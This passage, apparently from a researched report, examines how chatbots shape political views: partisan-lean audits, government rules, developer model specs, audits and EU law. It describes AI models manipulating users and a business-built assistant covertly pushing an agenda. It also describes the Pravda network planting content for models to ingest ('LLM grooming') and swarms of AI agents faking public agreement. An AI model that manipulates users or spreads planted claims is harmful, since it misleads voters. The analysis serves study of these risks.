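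Test results from Vetto, a company that tests AI models, seem to contradict Convovo's description of Grok as partisan. Vetto ran 54 scenarios in which a model playing the user put political pressure on a chatbot over 26 to 30 messages. Grok 4.3, an older version, passed the neutrality test 72% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8, 34% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These results can all be correct, because the tests measure different things. A forced choice shows how consistently a model leans one way, but not how far. Suppose a model rates the Democrat 0.1 points higher than the Republican on average. If the standard deviation of that gap across races is 0.05 points, the Democrat comes out ahead in about 98% of them. If the average gap is the same but the standard deviation is 1 point, the Democrat comes out ahead in only 54%. Vetto's test measures whether a model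 gives way under pressure, and a model with firm partisan views might not.

The result also depends on how much information the model has about the voter. Convovo's question didn't include the voter's opinions. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI 36,300 profiles of imaginary Japanese voters and asked which party each voter should support. Changing a voter's stance on one policy moved the share of recommendations for a party by 50 to 98 percentage points, according to Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. A model with a strong default may therefore still recommend a conservative party to a conservative voter.

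Web search can create or reverse a model's partisan lean. Parikh repeated 30 of his races with search switched off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in the other five races. Grok declined to choose in 27 and chose Democrats in the other three, so its Republican lean disappeared. With search on, Grok had cited posts on X in 41% of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%. Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in the model while Grok's comes from its searches, though 30 races is a small sample. In Japan, by contrast, searching X moved recommendations to the left, according to Stanford FSI.

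A developer's safeguards can also change without notice. A week after the midterms, the Princeton researchers used 167 users' accounts to ask ChatGPT whom the user should have voted for. In 34 of 616 answers, it named a candidate as the better match, usually a Democrat. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to voting-advice questions had cited Democracy Works, a non-profit source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. It took an outside audit on real accounts to reveal the change in advice, and the researchers say on CITP Blog that they can't tell whether the end of the election or the past tense of the question caused it.

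### Governments as regulators and customers

China regulates chatbot answers directly. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. A technical standard from February 2024 set tests for compliance. Developers had to reject any source of training data if more than 5% of it was illegal or harmful. Their models had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and could refuse no more than 5% of a set of sensitive but permitted ones.

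In January 2025, users of the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek noticed that it wouldn't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. DeepSeek had published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and within weeks the American company Perplexity released a retrained version that would discuss it. Outsiders can undo a government's influence by retraining a model if its weights are public and the outsiders know what to look for. Retraining helps people inside China only if they can get the altered version.

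The US government has mostly used its power as a customer to steer what models say. Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), says the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market, but it limits federal agencies to language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

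The order's text on neutrality names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump also urged companies that don't sell to the government to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". The request was not legally binding, but a company that trains one main model for all its customers could find it simplest to change everyone's answers.

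In December 2025, the White House budget office (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which requires every vendor to give agencies a usage policy, basic documentation and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask vendors to disclose system prompts, content filters, bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. These disclosures cover several of the controls that companies usually keep hidden, but they go to the agency, and the public may never see them.

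Critics think the policy is both too weak and too strong. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* cites a Stanford paper that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". If that is right, whoever enforces neutrality has to decide which departures from it matter.

Public objections have softened part of the policy. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, received more than 75 comments on a draft contract clause in the summer of 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final version dropped the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and calls for "reasonable efforts" at accuracy. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend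 them at any time. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she doesn't know what that phrase means and worries that officials could use it to reject content they dislike.

The Pentagon followed in October 2026 with contract language that gives companies 15 business days to respond to a notice about a possibly noncompliant output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. These rules are not evidence that any company has changed its model's political answers to keep a contract. Auditors would have to compare answers from before and after the rules to establish that.

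### Buying a model and its values

A government that buys a model also takes on choices the developer made. Suppose a city uses one supplier's chatbot to answer housing questions, and a resident asks whether a proposed limit on holiday lets is fair. Under the developer's written rules, the model may have to set out both sides, decline to answer, or put property rights or tenants' needs first. The council never voted on these options, and councillors may not know that anyone chose between them.

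Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this normative centralization, and compare it with dependence on the SWIFT payment network or GPS. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows someone is coercing it, but one that adopts a model's defaults may notice nothing, because the product works as its developer intended. The effect is greatest where officials lack the skill or authority to change the settings.

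Suppliers often let customers add their own instructions or retrain a model. A government can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, and several countries that share a language could adapt one together. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see three limits to this remedy: a few companies control the supply of chips, the leading suppliers offer support that open models usually lack, and somebody still has to decide whose values the adapted model should follow.

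A customer can try to overrule its AI supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI for any lawful purpose and labelled the company a supply chain risk when it refused, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* reports that the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude and that the GSA ended its agreement with the company. In March 2026 the GSA proposed a clause for all its AI vendors that would bar their systems from refusing work because of the vendor's own policies. Anthropic was still challenging its designation in court that October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

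The dispute was about permitted uses, not political opinions, but it raises the same question of who should set the limits. Voters can remove a government but not a developer, which favours the government's claim. Yet a government that can dictate a model's behaviour could use that power against its critics, and a developer's ability to refuse is one of the few obstacles to that. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the decision is made outside established democratic processes, whichever side seems more legitimate.

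### Advertisers and planted material

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised that the ads would not influence answers or appear next to political topics. Advertisers could still gain influence indirectly if a company started avoiding answers that upset its largest advertisers, but there is little evidence so far that this has happened.

Outsiders can affect answers without paying anyone, because chatbots depend on what they can find. States United's *AI and Elections* found that Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, accounted for 12.3% of the 3,481 links that AI systems cited in response to election questions. Miyazaki and Hall found that models in Japan treated the Communist Party's newspaper as ordinary news media. A party can gain an advantage this way just by publishing material where chatbots can read it, without trying to deceive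 them.

The "Pravda" network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, appears to be a deliberate attempt to influence what language models say. It copies articles across hundreds of domains that are awkward to read and have few human visitors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, infer that the articles are meant mainly for the software that collects text for language models. This tactic is called "LLM grooming".

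Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and found that they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. They also found that 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed.

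Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim neutrally, in a way that assumed it was true, and as someone trying to spread it, so two thirds of its prompts invited the false answer. That is a fair test of whether a propagandist can use a chatbot, but it overstates how often a curious reader would get a false answer.

Alyukov and colleagues explain the failures differently. They found that chatbots tended to cite these sites on what they call data voids, obscure topics that reliable outlets had not covered. On this view, the remedy is both better filters and more good reporting on neglected subjects.

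If a chatbot finds a Pravda article through a web search, the developer can block the site, but a claim the model absorbed in training is much harder to remove. The audits show that chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims or cite its pages, but not that the network has lastingly changed what any model learned. Schroeder and colleagues describe such lasting change as the long-term danger.

### Swarms that imitate public agreement

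An actor with no control over any major model can still use AI to change what people think their neighbours believe. Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in January 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep persistent identities and memories
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond
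- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms

Older networks of fake accounts posted the same text on a schedule, and platforms learned to look for accounts that behaved too much alike. In a swarm of AI-run accounts, each account could have its own slang, posting times and history. The swarm's operator could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. Open models make such swarms cheaper to run, and developers can't switch off an open model once someone has a copy.

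Faked agreement is more dangerous than any single message. Suppose 200 residents discuss the limit on holiday lets in a local forum, with 120 in favour and 80 against. An operator then adds 100 personas who oppose it. Support in the forum falls from 60% to 40%, although no resident has changed her mind. Residents who take their cue from the group may then start to oppose the limit. The personas add no independent judgement, but readers and officials running a consultation may count them as 100 separate opinions.

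Researchers have documented deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, as well as fabricated news outlets and the Pravda network. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish this evidence from the effects of full swarms on democracy, which are a forecast. They expect the harms to depend on how platforms rank content, what earns money and how people react. Some users may move to smaller communities or return to trusted news outlets, which would reduce the damage.

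In the best-studied earlier campaign, run by Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no change in opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits of cost and speed on such human-run operations. But a cheaper campaign still has to reach people who don't already agree with it, and their paper gives no field evidence that a swarm of AI-run accounts has done so.

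Swarm operators have no customers or brand to lose, so the pressures that restrain AI companies have little effect on them. Users can't leave a platform in protest at fake accounts they don't recognise. Platforms have mixed incentives because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, but may eventually drive people away if a site fills up with them. Even exposure may not hurt an operator who wants to spread distrust, because people who learn that some voices in a debate were fake may start to doubt the real ones.

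## Safeguards against concentrated influence

Most proposed safeguards concern developers and public institutions, because they have more to lose from exposure than the operators of fake accounts do. Some spread influence across more models or protect human judgments from AI influence. Others let outsiders inspect a model, give the public a say in its rules, or set legal limits on what it may do.

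### Using more than one model

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI from several providers. Contracts would require portable data and common technical standards, so that an office could switch models without redesigning its work.

Otherwise the supplier decides when a model is withdrawn. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). An office that had tested its procedures on that model in ChatGPT would have had a month to test a replacement.

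An institution can also run several models on the same material and have staff check the cases where they disagree. Suppose a city uses two models to decide whether each of 10,000 submissions raises a legal objection, and each model is right 90% of the time. The value of the comparison depends on how many errors the models share:

| Overlap between the models' errors | Submissions on which they disagree | Submissions both get wrong |
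|---|---|---|
| Only what chance produces | 1,800 | 100 |
| Half of each model's errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| All errors | 0 | 1,000 |

Staff who read only the disagreements would never find the errors in the last column. They might find it reassuring that the models rarely disagree, although this could mean that both make the same mistakes. They could test for this by checking a random sample of the submissions on which the models agree. In a sample of 300, they would expect about 4 errors if the models' errors overlap only by chance and about 17 if the models share half their errors.

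Open-weight models give an institution more control, because it can keep a version for as long as it likes and change the model's instructions. Some large developers offer them, including OpenAI, which released two in August 2025. But a city that runs its own copy still gets the values and errors the model acquired in training, unless it retrains the model. If ten cities each ran their own copy of the same model, they could all make the same mistake.

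Individuals can switch chatbots, and ChatGPT's falling share of visits suggests that many do. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) points out that switching is harder when a model is built into a device or a product that people use for other reasons. People also have no reason to switch because of a slant they can't detect.

### Recording human judgments first

Several opinions are worth little more than one if everybody reads the same AI answer before forming a view. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a remedy for institutions made up of AI agents. In a journal where AI systems review each other's papers, for example, the reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and each would record a judgment before seeing the others'. The paper cites formal models in which more communication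 sometimes makes a group settle on one answer too early.

The same precaution could work for people. An official would write down a provisional decision and the main reason for it before opening the AI's recommendation. This would protect the official's own view and show how the advice affects decisions. If 500 officials each decided a case and 60 changed their decision after reading the advice, an auditor could check how many of the changes were improvements.

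The main drawback of having people review a case before they see the AI's output is the time it takes. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on a default judgment, and an AI assistant would save them little time if they had to review every file without it first. A court could instead withhold the AI's output at first in a random tenth of cases. The court could then measure the AI's influence, but this would not protect the judgments in the other nine tenths.

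Few institutions have adopted safeguards this systematic. The AI conference AAAI kept at least two human reviews for every paper that received an AI review, and X lets outside developers' AI writers compete with its own. Törnberg presents his principles as hypotheses to test on matched groups of AI agents, but those experiments would not show how busy officials respond to the same rules.

### What developers promise

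Two of the largest developers publish rules for how their models should treat users' own judgment. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), ranks instructions at five levels (root, system, developer, user and guideline), with higher levels overriding lower ones. OpenAI also commits to not allowing "targeted or scaled" manipulation, or uses that undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

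OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only explicit instructions can override. The company reasons that an explicit instruction keeps any change in the model's stance visible.

But many businesses build their own products on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledges that people who use those products may not know what instructions the business has given. A landlords' association could build a housing assistant and tell it to argue against limits on holiday lets. The instruction would be explicit to the model, but a tenant would see only the answer. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that an earlier version of the Model Spec barred businesses from presenting an assistant as neutral while it secretly pushed an agenda. That rule would cover the housing assistant if it were presented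 as neutral, but someone would have to notice the deception before the rule could be enforced.

OpenAI has pledged never to use hidden system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and says it does not intend to optimise ChatGPT's answers for revenue. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow its further principles on openness and customisation, but doesn't require them to. OpenAI expects businesses that restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors, but competition won't correct a restriction or slant that users can't see.

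OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently in August 2026, when it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Its summaries of these revisions list no changes to the rules on manipulation or objectivity.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in its current style in January 2026, covers users' independence in more detail. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, because a model that nudges everyone it talks to could affect society far more than one person who does the same. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political questions. Businesses can change some defaults, for example to get one-sided arguments for debate practice.

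The two companies have similar aims and differ mostly in method. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which discusses an earlier version of the spec, also describes helping users make their own decisions and not steering them with an agenda. But OpenAI relies heavily on ranked rules and examples, while Anthropic explains its values at length and leaves more to the model's judgment. Anthropic therefore addresses belief offloading more directly, but it is hard to test whether a model "encourages independent thinking", and easier to test whether it ignored an instruction it should have followed.

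Both companies write these rules themselves. OpenAI says it doesn't train models to decide on their own which instructions benefit society, because the company would then be judging morality at a very broad level. But deciding which instructions outrank others is also a choice about values, and OpenAI makes it for hundreds of millions of people.

### Can outsiders check compliance?

OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new rule, teach something unintended or miss unusual situations. In March 2026 the company released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the rules as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better, though part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules written after their release.

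Outsiders can use these scenarios, but a few examples per rule will miss rare failures. If a model breaks a rule in one of every 1,000 conversations, the chance that n test conversations reveal no failure is:

0.999ⁿ

If a chatbot gives a manipulative answer in one of every 1,000 conversations, testers who run 500 conversations have a 61% chance of finding none. They would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A failure this rare could still matter. If people send the chatbot 180 million political messages a week, the same rate per message would produce 180,000 manipulative answers.

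The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Testers mostly have to guess what people ask, because only the company sees it. The Princeton researchers who audited ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms worked around this by using volunteers' accounts, but they had only 160. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms and search engines. The AI Act gives no similar right to study chatbot conversations, which are often far more private than social media posts. A company could reduce the privacy problem by running researchers' analyses on its own computers and releasing only totals, but the researchers would have to trust the company to run them properly.

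Tests can also go out of date quickly. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in two settings and accidentally shortened it in a third, called Extended, which it restored on 4 February. The change was unrelated to politics, but it shows that a model can behave differently for weeks without anyone rewriting a published rule. An audit's results therefore apply mainly to the version and settings that the auditors used.

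Researchers have tests for several of the relevant traits, such as DeliberationBench for influence on policy views and "flip tests" for bias, but no single score can establish that a model respects its users' judgment.

Public institutions can make inspection easier by keeping records. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues would require a decision record for each case their AI handles, with the input, the versions of the model and its instructions, the sources it retrieved, the tools it used and how uncertain the model was. An auditor who wants to rerun a disputed case also needs the same version of the model, which is another reason to insist on access to old versions.

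Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also support personhood credentials for public comments and petitions. These credentials use cryptography to let someone prove that they are a real, distinct person without revealing who they are. They could stop an AI swarm from posing as 100 residents, but they could not stop a chatbot from giving 100 real residents the same slanted advice.

### Democracy Levels

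An audit can reveal a slant without giving anyone the power to remove it. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework therefore rates how much power an organisation transfers to the public, from L0, where one authority decides alone, to L5, where public bodies also control the decision-making process. The framework was inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The table applies it to a company writing rules on AI persuasion.

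| Level | The public's role | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes them |
| L1 | Informs | A public panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them |
| L2 | Specifies | The panel writes rules that take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure set in advance |
| L3 | Binds | The company must adopt the panel's rules if they are feasible |
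| L4 | Binds, with automatic triggers | A condition set in advance, such as the launch of a new model, starts a binding process |
| L5 | Governs the process | Public bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions, and can limit a transfer of power to, say, two years. The level measures only how much power the public has. Ovadya and colleagues also assess the quality of the process, the authority's ability to bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it. If participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, a higher level could lock in a bad decision.

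Most existing examples are at the bottom of the scale. In 2023 Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and evaluate principles for a research model, and later used one of the clauses in a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues treat this as a step from L0 to L1. They place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, because these are binding, but at L1 for its policy advice. Meta's Community Forums, unlike the board, are meant to be representative of the public, but they only inform the company. None of these examples gives binding power to a representative group of the public.

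Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research in which models trained on publicly drafted constitutions were about as safe as those trained on developers' rules, and less biased. They suggest letting different countries or regions write their own constitutions, so that no single one becomes the standard for everyone.

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision has large effects on people who didn't make it and can't easily avoid its effects. Political persuasion by a popular chatbot fits this description, because people who never use the chatbot still live under the government that its users help elect. Critics argue that public processes would slow companies down, or that governments should simply regulate the companies. Ovadya and colleagues reply that deliberation need not be slow if people invest in better methods, and that companies have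 the technical knowledge and can act sooner than legislators. These claims rest on argument rather than test results. Some of the framework's developers also work for Meta or Remesh, which run public processes or sell software for them.

### Grading one consultation

The UK consultation on disability benefits, which used Consult to help sort 87,738 answers, shows how the framework applies to a government:

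- **Who set the question?** The government did. Respondents could criticise the proposals but not change what the consultation was about.
- **Who chose the model?** The Incubator for AI, a government team, built the tool, so this decision also stayed with officials.
- **Who could contest the summary?** Policy staff could edit the themes and look up the original answers. Consult has no equivalent step for the people who wrote them.
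- **Who made the binding decision?** Ministers kept that power, and changes to the law need Parliament's approval.

The consultation is L1 at most, because the answers only informed the government. It may be L0, because Ovadya and colleagues define a democratic process as one in which participants have a kind of equality at an essential stage, and an open consultation gives more influence to people with the time and organisation to respond. Taiwan's assembly on deepfake advertisements is a clearer case of L1, because its 447 members were chosen at random and legislators made the decision.

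Moving the benefits consultation to a higher level without other changes would be a mistake, because if the most frequent themes became binding, a well-organised campaign could write government policy. A safer design would give the responses to a randomly selected panel, which would check the AI's summary against a sample of the originals and write a specific proposal. At L2, the government would have to carry out the proposal unless it vetoed it on grounds published in advance. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose a weaker duty for AI regulators, who would have to adopt a citizens' assembly's recommendations or publicly justify departing from them.

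The case for moving up the scale is less clear for a government than for a company. Voters chose the members of Parliament and can remove them, but nobody elected the panel. The framework measures the transfer of power away from a single authority, so it fits a company that answers only to its shareholders better than a government that already answers to voters.

### What governments lack

Many governments could not yet supervise such a process. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that public bodies lack the staff, procurement rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks to do so. He describes a common pattern in which an agency with few technical staff writes a loose specification and the supplier interprets it generously. Nobody can enforce the contract's accountability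 clauses in practice, and the agency either gives up its right to audit the software or rarely uses that right.

AI tools for deliberation have no established standard or certification, unlike election technology, which has international monitoring norms. Weinberg wants bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization to set minimum requirements. Independent testers would check whether an AI summary preserves dissenting and unusual views at least as well as human analysts do, and a tool that failed could not be used in public deliberation. Agencies would also require a serious audit before renewing a contract.

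He would also give participants a right to check the results. They would see how the tool had categorised and weighted their contributions, and groups would correct the summary before it reached decision-makers. In his hypothetical example, a state receives 15,000 responses on healthcare in three languages. The tool files Spanish speakers' worries about undocumented residents under "access and affordability", and nobody notices that the specific concern has gone. A participant who wrote about it would be more likely to notice than an expert auditor who checks average accuracy.

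When participants review a summary, the most motivated people are likely to send the most corrections, and an organised group could use the review to rewrite the summary. Organisers could limit this by asking a random sample of participants to check the summary.

Weinberg diagnoses these problems but does not measure how many governments have them. The UK is a partial exception, since its own staff built and evaluated Consult and published the results. Weinberg's claim that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist is too confident. Software can collect and sort tens of thousands of contributions, but nobody has shown that it lets that many people exchange reasons, which deliberation requires.

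### Legal limits on manipulation

The EU has the most extensive legal limits. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
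4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A chatbot designed to frighten people into selling their homes by citing invented studies could meet all four conditions. But one that moves millions of users one point towards rent control probably would not, because it would be hard to show that any particular person decided differently or suffered significant harm. The ban is also poorly suited to cases where nobody designed the chatbot's slant.

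The Act's transparency duties began to apply in August 2026. Developers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Developers of new systems must also mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties help with impersonation but do less about persuasion, because labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in the research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

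The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to addressing concentrated influence. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most powerful models agree to assess and reduce four systemic risks, including "harmful manipulation", which covers the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter with these safety duties, and Meta refused to sign. Developers still propose their own thresholds for acceptable risk, and their full reports go to the regulator, so the public has to rely on whatever summary they publish.

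The EU has postponed some other protections. The Act treats AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect in July. The ban on manipulation remains in force. Even when the postponed duties apply, they may not cover a general chatbot that affects voters without being intended to.

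The United States has no comparable federal ban, but older laws cover some forms of deception. In January 2024, robocalls with a fake Joe Biden voice told an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to save their vote for November, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report. Weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices. Trump's order on "woke AI" covers only what federal agencies buy. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks by deaths, injuries and financial damage, which leaves out effects on public belief.

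Britain has no general AI law. The Elections Act 2022 requires much digital campaign material to name its promoter. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to send a knowingly false message with intent to cause non-trivial harm. Both laws can apply to AI-written material, but neither covers an accurate chatbot answer that leaves out one side's best arguments.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI laws generally focus on harm to individuals and on specific uses. A regulator can investigate one deceptive answer more easily than a slight narrowing in the range of beliefs across a country.

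### Free expression and the regulator of truth

A law that covered slanted answers would require someone to decide what a fair answer is, and American courts are especially reluctant to give governments that power. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content on free-speech grounds, after a challenge by a man who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's own answers are protected speech, but users also have an interest in receiving them. If developers risked a fine for every misleading political answer, they might have their models refuse political questions, and voters would lose a source that has helped some people learn facts.

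A regulator of truth could also concentrate influence further. When companies' models lean in unrelated directions, some of the slant cancels out across the population. If one agency tells all the companies how to describe a disputed policy, a mistake in its instructions reaches all their users, with no opposing slant to offset it. People who benefit from the answers may also gain control of the agency. China's government already uses content standards to keep criticism of the state out of chatbots.

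Governments can reduce this danger by regulating methods and disclosure instead of opinions. A court can decide whether a recording imitated a candidate's voice, or whether a company hid a sponsor's payment, without deciding whether the candidate's tax plan is sound. The drawback is that honest but selective persuasion remains legal, as it is for newspapers and campaigners.

Even narrow rules need interpretation. Törnberg suggests that evaluators in AI institutions should record their reasons and that independent bodies should hear appeals. The same principles would suit a regulator or an official auditor. He warns that appeals can repeat the original bias if the people who hear them aren't independent, and that judging evaluators by past performance can encourage conformity.

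Some people would leave the problem to markets and social norms, because societies eventually adapted to the printing press and the internet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that the time for adjustment may have shrunk from decades to years, and that concentrated economic power can weaken the institutions that would have to adapt. This supports acting early, but it doesn't show whether a particular regulator would do better than the companies it supervises. That depends on whether courts, voters and rival institutions can overrule the regulator.
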